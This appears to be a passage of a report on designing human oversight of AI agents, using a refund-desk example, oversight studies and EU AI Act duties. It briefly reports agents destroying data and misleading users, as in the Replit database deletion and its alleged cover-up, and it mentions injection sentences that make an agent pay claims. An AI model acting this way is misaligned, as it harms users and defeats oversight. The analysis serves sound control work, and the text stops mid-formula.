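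People can disregard an output and carry on only if it doesn't take effect by itself and there is another way to do the work. An employee who distrusts the agent's recommendation needs to see the order and the photograph, and needs a payment form that works without the agent. If the retailer scrapped the old form to save money, the customer gets no answer when the employee ignores the agent.

To override an output, a person replaces it with their own decision, and the system has to give that decision priority. Suppose an employee grants a refund that the agent refused. If the claim still looks open the next time the agent runs, the agent may refuse the refund again. The record therefore needs a field, which the agent can't edit, showing that an employee made the decision.

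Reversing an output means undoing its effects, so the system needs a copy of the earlier state and a way to restore it. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* page describes snapshots that cover the code, the project's files, the conversation with the agent and connected databases. The databases matter because old code may not work with a newer database. A snapshot can't reverse a bank payment, so the retailer has to build in a hold before the payment goes out, while it can still be cancelled. Staff should also be able to find and use the recovery tools without asking the agent, given what Replit's agent told Lemkin.

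Designing a safe state takes more thought than adding an off-switch. About a hundred payments may be pending in the ten-minute hold when an employee presses stop. If the bank still releases them, the stop prevents none of them. If it cancels them, honest customers lose refunds that the agent has already promised. The retailer might send new claims to employees and freeze the pending payments until staff have checked them, but it has to choose this in advance and make sure the bank can freeze payments.

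People also need a milder intervention than stopping the system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of automatic braking in trucks. The system can brake unnecessarily when cars join a motorway close in front of the truck, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time. The system then resumes and signals that it has done so. The refund desk could have a similar button that sends all claims about one faulty kettle model to staff until the end of the day.

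### Documents that record the delegation

A rule table shows what an agent may do but not why a team chose to use an agent. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose two documents to cover both questions. They criticize teams for leaving these decisions hidden in prompts and tool settings.

A team completes the first document, the Agency Justification Record, before anyone chooses the system's architecture. The team uses six criteria to assess whether an agent is justified over simpler software. Arora and colleagues apply these criteria to a system that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital and one that comments on programmers' code.

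| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended task | Yes: nobody can fix the steps in advance | No: the checks are well defined |
| Unstructured information | Yes: clinical notes, insurers' letters | No: code and explicit rules |
| Actions across several systems | Yes: patient records, insurers' systems | No: it only reads code changes |
| Progress that people can evaluate | Yes: clinician's sign-off, state of the medication check | Yes: accuracy of comments |
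| Bounded risk | Yes: nothing is final without a clinician | Yes: a developer checks each comment |
| Measurable advantage | Yes: a target of at least 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes | No: little expected gain |

The discharge agent goes ahead, but the code reviewer becomes a simpler program that prompts a model. Nobody can verify the last criterion before building the agent, but setting a target in advance makes it harder to declare success regardless of the result.

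The record also lists reasons to reject an agent no matter how many criteria it meets: a fixed workflow already does the job, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat. Read literally, the third reason would rule out the discharge agent, since a wrong medication list can kill a patient. Approving it makes sense only if the rule applies just to what the agent may do on its own, and the record should include that limit.

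The second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sets the terms for an agent that passes. It has six fields, which the retailer might fill in as follows.

| Field | What it settles | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, what counts as success, and when to stop | Settle damage claims; hand over after two failed searches for an order |
| Authority | What the agent may do alone, only propose, or never do | The rule table above |
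| Information and memory | Which sources to trust, what to keep and for how long | The courier's record outranks the customer's message; delete photographs after 90 days |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Send conflicting records to an employee |
| Assurance | Monitoring, logs and simulated attacks | Test with messages that contain hidden instructions |
| Evolution | Versions, repeat tests, rollback and incident response | Retest every limit before a new model pays anyone |

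Stop conditions are easy to forget. Arora and colleagues treat "keep trying" as a decision that someone has to make, and they blame much runaway behaviour on the failure to make it.

The authority field has three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the discharge agent reads charts and compares medication lists without review. In the advisory tier, it drafts instructions for a clinician to approve. The prohibited tier covers signing discharge orders and sending instructions to the patient. Because each action has its own tier, the hospital could later let the agent send routine instructions itself while a clinician still signs every order.

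The refund desk needs a fourth tier for actions that go ahead unless someone cancels them. A policy also needs a default for unlisted actions. For example, one part of the discharge system works with the outpatient booking system, but the example policy doesn't place booking an appointment in any tier. The safest default is to refuse any unlisted action, even though staff will then have to add a few harmless ones later.

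Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its "delegation envelope". They prove that if an organisation only makes existing conditions stricter, the new envelope always lies inside the old one, so lowering a refund limit, for example, can't accidentally permit something new. The result no longer holds if the same update adds a tool or a role, so a retailer that wants to restrict an agent quickly should make other improvements later.

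Arora and colleagues developed both documents with two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested the documents on real systems. They are useful as checklists, but nobody has shown that teams who fill them in have fewer accidents.

### Adjusting autonomy and agency separately

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe tactics for changing an agent's autonomy or its agency in regulated settings. They take their five levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues and add five levels of agency. At the lowest level of agency, the agent only reasons about text it receives. The next four levels add, in turn, local tools, read access to outside sources, the power to make changes that are easy to undo, and the power to make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They argue mainly that people catch fewer errors as autonomy rises, so an agent with more autonomy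 should usually have less agency.

Three of the tactics change autonomy. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step so a person can review it, however confident the agent is. With escalation, the agent stops only when it is unsure or outside its scope. Delegation raises autonomy by giving another agent a step that a person would otherwise do, which makes errors harder to trace.

The other three change agency. Tool provisioning adds or removes a tool. Tool fencing keeps the tool but restricts what it accepts. The tool itself enforces the restriction, so the restriction holds even if the model attempts something forbidden. Write staging turns a final action into a draft that someone or something must later confirm. Replit's separation of databases is a kind of fencing. Staging would have suited Yue's inbox, with the agent moving emails to a folder for her to empty.

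In one of Safin and Balta's examples, the control mode changes for a single step. A public-sector organisation uses agents to sort incoming documents, summarise them and email them to the right department. Originally, an expert approved each email before it went out. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers removed this checkpoint and sent an item to an expert only when the sorting software's confidence fell below a threshold. The agents kept the same restricted access and still wrote a justification for every item, so auditors could check decisions under either arrangement.

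Safin and Balta don't give the threshold or the error rates, so it's hard to judge whether the change was wise. Escalation also misses items that the software sorts wrongly with high confidence, which are sent without human review. Safin and Balta count the emails as reversible because the recipient can notice a misdirected document. That's fair if the mistake only causes a delay, but if the document is a citizen's medical letter, the wrong department has already read it.

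### What one approval covers

Even a well-enforced approval can cover a single step when it should cover the combined result. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a cracked coffee machine, and the agent ships a replacement, as the policy allows. Two days later the customer asks for a refund on the same machine, and an employee sees the photograph and approves $300. Both steps follow the rules, but together they give the customer a free coffee machine without anyone having decided to do so.

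Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes this as a gap between levels. Users authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log can show dozens of approvals without showing where they led. Huang uses the Replit deletion as an example, though it fits the argument less well than the coffee machine does. Deleting a live database is dangerous as a single operation, and a gate on that operation would have stopped it. (Huang also writes that the agent invented 4,000 user records to hide the damage, a detail that appears in neither Fortune's report nor SaaStr's account.)

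Armesto and Kolb put the problem formally. A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₖ is authorised only if

every aⱼ is inside the envelope at its step, and G(a₁, …, aₖ) holds.

G is a condition on the whole sequence, covering things like the order of steps, the total risk, and who did what. For example, a company may let an employee draft and approve payments but forbid anyone from doing both for the same payment. Checking each step separately cannot enforce that rule.

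Limits have the same problem. In another of Armesto and Kolb's examples, an agent may rebook a domestic trip without asking, as long as the fare rises by no more than $200. If a meeting moves three times and each new flight costs $150 more than the last, every change is within the limit, but the trip costs $450 extra. A limit on the total for the trip would catch this.

Each approval should therefore cover something close to the outcome people care about. The employee at the refund desk should see everything the retailer has already given the customer for that order, and the rule program should keep running totals for each order and customer. For a longer task, a person can approve the intended result and its total cost at the start, and the agent has to ask again if either changes. This also reduces the number of approvals, so the reviewer can spend longer on each. But a condition like G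 catches only the combinations someone thought of, and Armesto and Kolb's framework is conceptual, so they don't test how many combinations such conditions would miss.

### Whether intervention defeats the purpose

One objection to these gates and buttons is that, if employees keep correcting the agent, the retailer is paying for both the software and the work it was supposed to replace.

Herrmann largely accepts the premise, arguing that users shouldn't have to watch an AI system in detail or correct it routinely. If they do, the organisation should replace or reconfigure the system. Users should intervene only in exceptional cases, and the effects should end after a set time or a single case. Herrmann compares this to the knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to one cup. If almost everyone turns the knob, someone should change the preset amount. Similarly, if employees at the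 refund desk often override refusals for parcels from one courier, the retailer should change the rule for that courier. It can do this only if the system records each override and the reason for it.

This is a good answer for corrections, but it shouldn't be applied to approvals that an organisation chose because errors are severe. A clinician who signs every discharge order is doing what the design intends. A low number of interventions also doesn't show that an agent is reliable. Herrmann points out that many employees will reject an AI system's output only if their organisation backs them, so a retailer that ranks its staff by refunds processed per hour will probably see very few overrides. There is little evidence either way. Herrmann knows of isolated features like the coffee knob but of no complete, systematically designed interface for intervention, which makes the idea hard to test.

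## Testing the control mode before release

Before release, the retailer can measure how well its employees catch the agent's mistakes by showing them refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many they stop.

The retailer can use the agent's 1% error rate to work out how many wrong refunds will reach a reviewer, but not how many the reviewer will notice. Some errors are easy to see, such as a $400 payment for a $40 kettle, while others look like any correct refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

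Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. Although participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

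### A test of the employee and the agent together

The retailer should set the pass mark before the test. Review pays for itself at a catch rate of 25%, but the retailer may want more protection, so suppose it requires 50%. No calculation yields the right figure because, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out, there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Choosing the figure in advance at least prevents managers from settling on whatever rate the staff reach. The retailer should count a refund as caught only if an employee stops it before the money leaves.

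Next, the retailer needs claims with known answers, such as old ones that an investigation settled. It can mix in errors that the agent made during development and rarer ones that would be expensive, including honest claims that the agent wrongly refused. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who fixed the hidden fault ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a test full of easy errors would overstate the catch rate.

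Some planted errors should be in a step before the final output, for example a refund that looks right but belongs to another customer's order. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. It also argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so even a good set of planted errors will be incomplete.

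Errors should be about as rare in the test as in real use. If one claim in three is wrong, reviewers will learn to expect errors and look harder than they would in real use. Attention may fade quickly when the agent is doing well. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed. Those who had one task with correct code in between fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

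A test with a realistic error rate takes a long time. An employee who checks 120 refunds an hour sees 480 in a four-hour session, about five of them wrong. Ten employees working two sessions each see about 96 errors. Suppose they catch 60%. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 50% to 70%, and the true uncertainty is larger because one careless employee affects several results. The retailer could get a more precise figure by planting more errors, but the employees would then be more alert than they are in normal work.

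The reviewers should be the employees who will do the job, working sessions as long as a normal shift with the usual screen, queue, targets and interruptions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and proxy measures. A company testing its own staff can largely avoid both, but the employees will still know they are taking part in a test. They will probably be more careful than usual, so the retailer should treat the measured catch rate as optimistic.

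Finally, the retailer should compare three arrangements on similar claims: employees alone, the agent alone, and the agent with a reviewer. The illustrative result below is for 5,000 refunds. As before, it assumes that a wrong payment costs $200, a wrongly blocked refund $20 and a review $0.50. It also assumes that handling a claim entirely by hand costs $3.

| | Employee alone | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
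|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds paid | 75 | 50 | 20 |
| Correct refunds blocked | 150 | 0 | 99 |
| Total mistakes | 225 | 50 | 119 |
| Cost of mistakes | $18,000 | $10,000 | $5,980 |
| Cost of staff time | $15,000 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Total cost | $33,000 | $10,000 | $8,480 |

The reviewer more than doubles the number of mistakes but still saves the retailer $1,520, because paying a false claim costs ten times as much as blocking a good one. The retailer would remove the reviewer if it looked only at accuracy, and would overlook 99 annoyed customers if it looked only at the catch rate, so it should choose its measure of success along with the pass mark.

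The comparison doesn't show why reviewers miss errors. They may lack the knowledge to spot them, or they may know the right answer and defer to the agent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to isolate the second problem, automation bias, by counting the cases in which a person's first judgement was right but they changed it after seeing a wrong output. To do this, the retailer has to ask for the employee's answer before showing the agent's. Answering first may itself make people think harder, so a separate group should take this test.

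### Whether there is time to intervene

An employee who is on the loop also has to be fast enough. Supervision can work only if

time to alert + time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

Supervision can fail even if the employee judges every flagged refund correctly. Suppose the retailer's software flags a wrong refund 1 minute into the bank's ten-minute hold. The employee is helping another customer and notices the alert 6 minutes later, takes 2 minutes to decide that the refund is wrong, and needs 3 minutes to cancel it through the bank's website. This takes 1 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 12 minutes, so the money leaves 2 minutes before the employee can cancel the refund.

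The retailer has three ways to fix this. It can require approval before such refunds go out, so that a slow employee delays the payment instead of missing the chance to stop it. It can ask the bank to hold payments for fifteen minutes, which leaves three minutes to spare. Or it can speed up the reversal. A cancel button that takes 30 seconds would cut the total to 9.5 minutes, which meets the deadline, but an employee slightly slower than usual would still miss it.

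Average times can hide this problem. If the whole sequence averages eight minutes but takes more than ten in a fifth of cases, the flagged refunds in those cases will go out before anyone can stop them. The retailer should time the full sequence many times, including when several alerts arrive together, and base its pass mark on the slow cases, for example by requiring 95% of interventions to finish within ten minutes.

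The time limit applies only to errors that trigger an alert, so the retailer also has to account for errors that the software misses or employees misjudge. If the software flags 80% of wrong refunds, employees judge 75% of those correctly, and they cancel 90% of the correctly judged ones in time, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54%. Nearly half of the wrong refunds would still go through, even if staff performed well on the alerts they saw.

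*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. To monitor a system, people need to have the right information, notice the important parts, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that can work in the time available. The retailer can find where its supervision fails by measuring each of these separately.

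The draft European standard on human oversight may eventually contain more detail on such tests. DIN's contents page lists clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias, but the headings give no method or pass mark.

### What experiments on human review have found

The best-known overview of human review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's agents. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (a gap of roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

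The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

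This pattern is awkward for a company releasing a strong model, because an average reviewer is more likely to lower the accuracy of a better agent. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who blocks many good refunds and a few disastrous ones can lower accuracy and still be worth having, as in the retailer's figures. Vaccaro and colleagues also analysed only tasks that researchers had chosen to study, which may not reflect how companies use AI.

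Experiments that plant wrong advice show how strongly people can defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the researchers had invented but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced ones' from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product with a 30% error rate would probably lose its users' trust, so the study shows that experts can be badly misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

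Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious planted errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to the errors did significantly worse.

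This is a problem for the AI Act's approach, which requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The physicians had presumably learned about AI's errors on their course, yet planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but a training certificate clearly can't replace a measured catch rate.

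Other trials found that people and AI did well together. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with the AI's help, 477 (9.1%) went from wrong to right. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 cases, so the trial is much better evidence that good advice helps doctors than that doctors catch bad advice. The figures suggest that about 460 assisted diagnoses were still wrong. If so, pathologists rejected or misread a correct prediction at least 340 times.

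A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar result. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Automation bias also seems weaker when people do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

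A trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, provides some support for this. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. The doctors were probably not copying the assessment, though the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed if it were wrong.

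These results vary so much that a retailer can't use the catch rate from someone else's study as its own. The radiologists' accuracy and the bird experiment would lead to opposite decisions about the same reviewer.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and he thinks requiring this oversight can do harm. Green (2022) argues that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give a "false sense of security". An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and when the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

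The argument applies to companies too. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants badly, and a recruiter signs off on each rejection. If the recruiter has two minutes per applicant and usually agrees with the software, this review protects few applicants. The employer still benefits, because it can tell a rejected applicant that a person made the decision and blame the recruiter if the decision was unfair. Without the recruiter, the employer might have had to ask whether the software was fit to use.

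Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it, show empirical evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval.

Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily and that bad oversight can create an illusion of control, but they argue that organisations can design for the conditions that make oversight work. They offer a template for recording who monitors what, who may intervene and how, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to find that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is useful, but filling in the template doesn't prove that oversight catches more errors as a result.

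Testing could provide that proof, though it is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares experiments with checklists, on which an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training and that the system has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every box even if its overseers caught only 10% of errors. An experiment measures whether overseers detect and correct errors, but it requires specialist skills, and its results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

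Green's claim that people can't do the job is too broad, because human reviewers improved on the AI in the bird experiment and others like it. But he is right about the burden of proof. An organisation that hasn't tested its reviewers has no good grounds for treating them as a safeguard, and a law that accepts their mere presence invites the abuse he describes.

Even a successful test answers only part of his objection, and the employer still has to justify using the software at all. If the recruiter catches half of the software's unfair rejections, the other half still reach applicants. Fairness is also hard to test with planted errors because, as Langer and colleagues note, it has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once.

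### What to change after a failed test

The right fix depends on why the test failed. If employees had the necessary information but overlooked it, the retailer should change the interface first. The screen might show the customer's earlier refunds beside the photograph, or highlight a mismatch between the claim and the courier's record. Rejecting a refund should also be as easy as approving one. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The retailer should test an explanation of the agent's reasoning, a popular remedy, before relying on it, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

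If employees catch errors in the first hour but miss them in the fourth, or do well only when the queue is short, the retailer needs more reviewers or shorter sessions. It may also need different reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Feedback might also help, since participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. But they had also had more practice by then, so the improvement may not be due to the feedback.

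When employees are too slow, the retailer should require approval or lengthen the hold. If they have plenty of time and still can't tell a good refund from a bad one, the retailer has to lower the agent's payment limit, restrict it to claims that staff can check, or consider an automated reviewer. Anthropic has compared automated review with human approval for its own coding agent.

After any of these changes, the retailer should run the test again with new claims, because staff may remember the old ones. It should also keep the original pass mark. A manager with a launch date will be tempted to accept 40% instead of 50%, especially after paying for two rounds of tests. If no affordable change gets the desk to 50%, the retailer should postpone the release or leave that class of refunds to its employees. A pass covers only the model, screen and staffing that the retailer tested, and reviewers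 may lose skill over time if the agent does most of the work.

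## Monitoring in use and the signals that reopen the choice

Once the refund agent is live, the retailer's test results begin to go out of date. Monitoring should show when the reasons for choosing a control mode no longer hold, so the retailer first needs a written list of those reasons.

Suppose employees approve refunds above $100 and the agent pays smaller ones after the ten-minute hold. The table lists what the retailer assumed when it chose this arrangement, with illustrative limits.

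| Assumption at release | Data that check it | What reopens the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an error in 1% of refunds | An audit of randomly chosen refunds | An error rate of 2% or more over a month |
| Reviewers catch at least half of the errors | Planted test cases | A catch rate below 50% over a quarter |
| Staff can cancel a flagged refund within ten minutes | Times in the payment log | More than 5% of cancellations come too late |
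| A wrong refund costs about $200 | Finance records, including money recovered | An average cost above $300 |
| Customers claim for damaged household goods | The mix of products and reasons for claims | Any new type of claim |

### From field data to a decision

The retailer collects these data, compares them with its assumptions, updates its risk estimate, decides whether to keep or change the mode, and records why.

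Suppose the monthly audit finds an error rate of 2%. A review costs $0.50 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, so at the old 1% rate it was worth reviewing refunds above about $83. At 2%, that threshold is $0.50 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $42. The retailer now has a reason to lower its approval limit from $100, if it has enough reviewers.

The right response depends on which assumption failed. Suppose instead that the agent still makes errors in 1% of refunds but the catch rate has dropped to 30%. That is below the retailer's pass mark, so the retailer should repair the review or restrict the agent before it considers cost. Following the formula alone would be a mistake, because the break-even price rises to about $167 and the retailer would review fewer refunds because its reviewers had got worse.

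The record should give the data, the decision, the person who made it and the date of the next check, even if the mode stays the same. The retailer might keep the $100 limit because one faulty batch of kettles caused the extra errors. If the record omits that explanation, the next reviewer may take 2% as the normal error rate.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has a similar cycle for high-risk systems, such as the retailer's software for ranking job applicants. Article 72, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data, which can come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system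 interacts with other AI systems. This could apply to the ranking software if applicants write their CVs with a chatbot.

The provider bases its post-market monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk through a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. The provider must use the monitoring data to look for risks it hadn't identified before, and the risk that remains after its safeguards must be acceptable. Neither article specifies when to change the control mode, but if the data show that the remaining risk is no longer acceptable, the provider needs stronger safeguards, which could include more human control.

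The provider also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify levels, so two providers could follow the draft and respond differently to the same error rate.

Under Article 26, the retailer, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, send the provider relevant information, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use (paragraph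 5). On this wording, it isn't enough for the retailer to add a second recruiter and keep using the system.

If the provider doesn't instruct the retailer to measure how many unfair rejections its recruiters catch, the retailer can follow every instruction without finding out. The provider won't know either, because it can't see the recruiters at work. A provider that relies on human oversight as a safeguard should therefore specify in its instructions how deployers must measure how well that oversight works and how often they must report the result.

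Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider short of time can send an incomplete report first.

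The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. For example, a provider that wants to retrain its ranking model to see whether a fault disappears should tell the authorities beforehand, and would be wise to keep the old version.

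The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. That is plausible for faults that look trivial to any single deployer. One employer may see just one odd rejection, while reports from fifty employers might show that the hiring software rejects people who took time off to care for a child. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, so authorities won't usually hear about near misses this way.

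It isn't entirely clear when all these duties begin. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Articles 9 and 26 are among the high-risk duties that now start in December 2027 or later. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so the Act's general start date, which was 2 August 2026, may apply to them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives that date for both articles, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says that incident reporting begins with the other high-risk duties. The later start makes more practical sense, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until then. A cautious provider will have its monitoring ready before this is settled.

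### Signals from daily work

An incident proves that a particular failure can happen, and a bad enough one can justify a change of mode by itself. A count of incidents is much weaker evidence of how often failures happen, because it depends on who has a reason to report them. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will often complain, but a customer who receives $400 for a $40 kettle probably won't. A retailer that counts complaints will therefore see mostly wrongful refusals, even if wrongful payments cost it more.

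Near misses are errors that did no harm because someone or something stopped them in time. If an employee cancels the $400 payment twenty seconds before the bank releases it, the retailer learns about the agent's error and how little time its staff have to spare, without losing the money. But near-miss reports also become more frequent when staff get better at reporting, and staff will soon report less if their manager treats every rise as bad news.

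An override shows that an employee disagreed with the agent, but not which of them was right. Frequent overrides can mean that the agent makes poor decisions or that staff distrust it unfairly. The retailer can separate these explanations by having someone else judge a sample of the disputed refunds without knowing who made which decision.

Changes in the number of escalations, the cases the agent hands to a person, are also hard to interpret. A rise may mean claims have become harder or a software update has made the agent more cautious. A fall may mean the agent has improved or it now fails to recognise the cases it can't handle. The retailer should therefore review the cases the agent did not escalate and count how many it got wrong.

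Reversals, such as a refusal that the retailer overturns on appeal, are better evidence of error because someone has examined the case a second time. But they arrive late, and only for customers who appeal. Failed attempts at reversal are worth counting separately. If the retailer chose its mode on the assumption that it could recover most wrong payments, but it recovers only one in ten, the assumption is false even if the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

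### Changes that make old evidence irrelevant

Other signals appear before anything has gone wrong. Suppose customers begin to send AI-generated photographs of broken kettles. The retailer can notice a change in the number of claims, their average value or their wording without knowing which claims are false. The agent may not have become less accurate, but its old error rate was measured on different claims, so the retailer needs a new audit.

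A new model version has a similar effect on the test results, even if it is better on average. It may make fewer of the errors reviewers have learned to spot and more of a kind they haven't seen. A new use is easier to miss because nobody has to install anything. If staff start asking the refund agent whether an overheating heater is covered by its warranty, a mistake could leave a dangerous product in someone's home, a harm the retailer never considered when it chose the mode.

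A newly discovered hazard can also reopen the choice, even if the retailer itself has had no losses. If another shop discovers a sentence that makes the agent pay any claim, every shop that uses the same provider has the same weakness, and those without losses have avoided them only because nobody has tried the sentence on them yet.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats evidence as supporting an agent's authority only if it is both valid and applicable to the current situation. The retailer's catch-rate test from March may still be valid, in the sense that the test was sound, but it isn't applicable once a new model makes different errors.

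A change in conditions can reopen the choice of how much human control to keep, even if the agent itself stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent evaluated under assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions while the model, strategy and tools stay the same. The agent might then be limited to smaller positions, trades that a person has approved, or recommendations only.

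When an agent's limits change, actions already under way need attention too. In another of Shajari's examples, an order is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. A worker program that treats the order as approved will carry out a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and checking the number again just before the trade. The refund desk has the same problem with payments in the ten-minute hold. If the retailer lowers the approval limit from $100 to $50, it has to decide whether a pending $80 refund now needs an employee's approval.

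Shajari tested the method only in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker, where it rejected outdated orders. The tests don't show that it would prevent harm in a real market. A company using the method also can't detect that an assumption behind a piece of evidence has failed unless someone wrote that assumption down.

### Why approval rates mislead

A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are working will probably look first at the approval rate, because the software records it automatically. Unfortunately, this number contains very little information about the catch rate. If a share p of actions are bad, reviewers catch a share d of them, and they never reject a good one, then

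approval rate = 1 − p × d.

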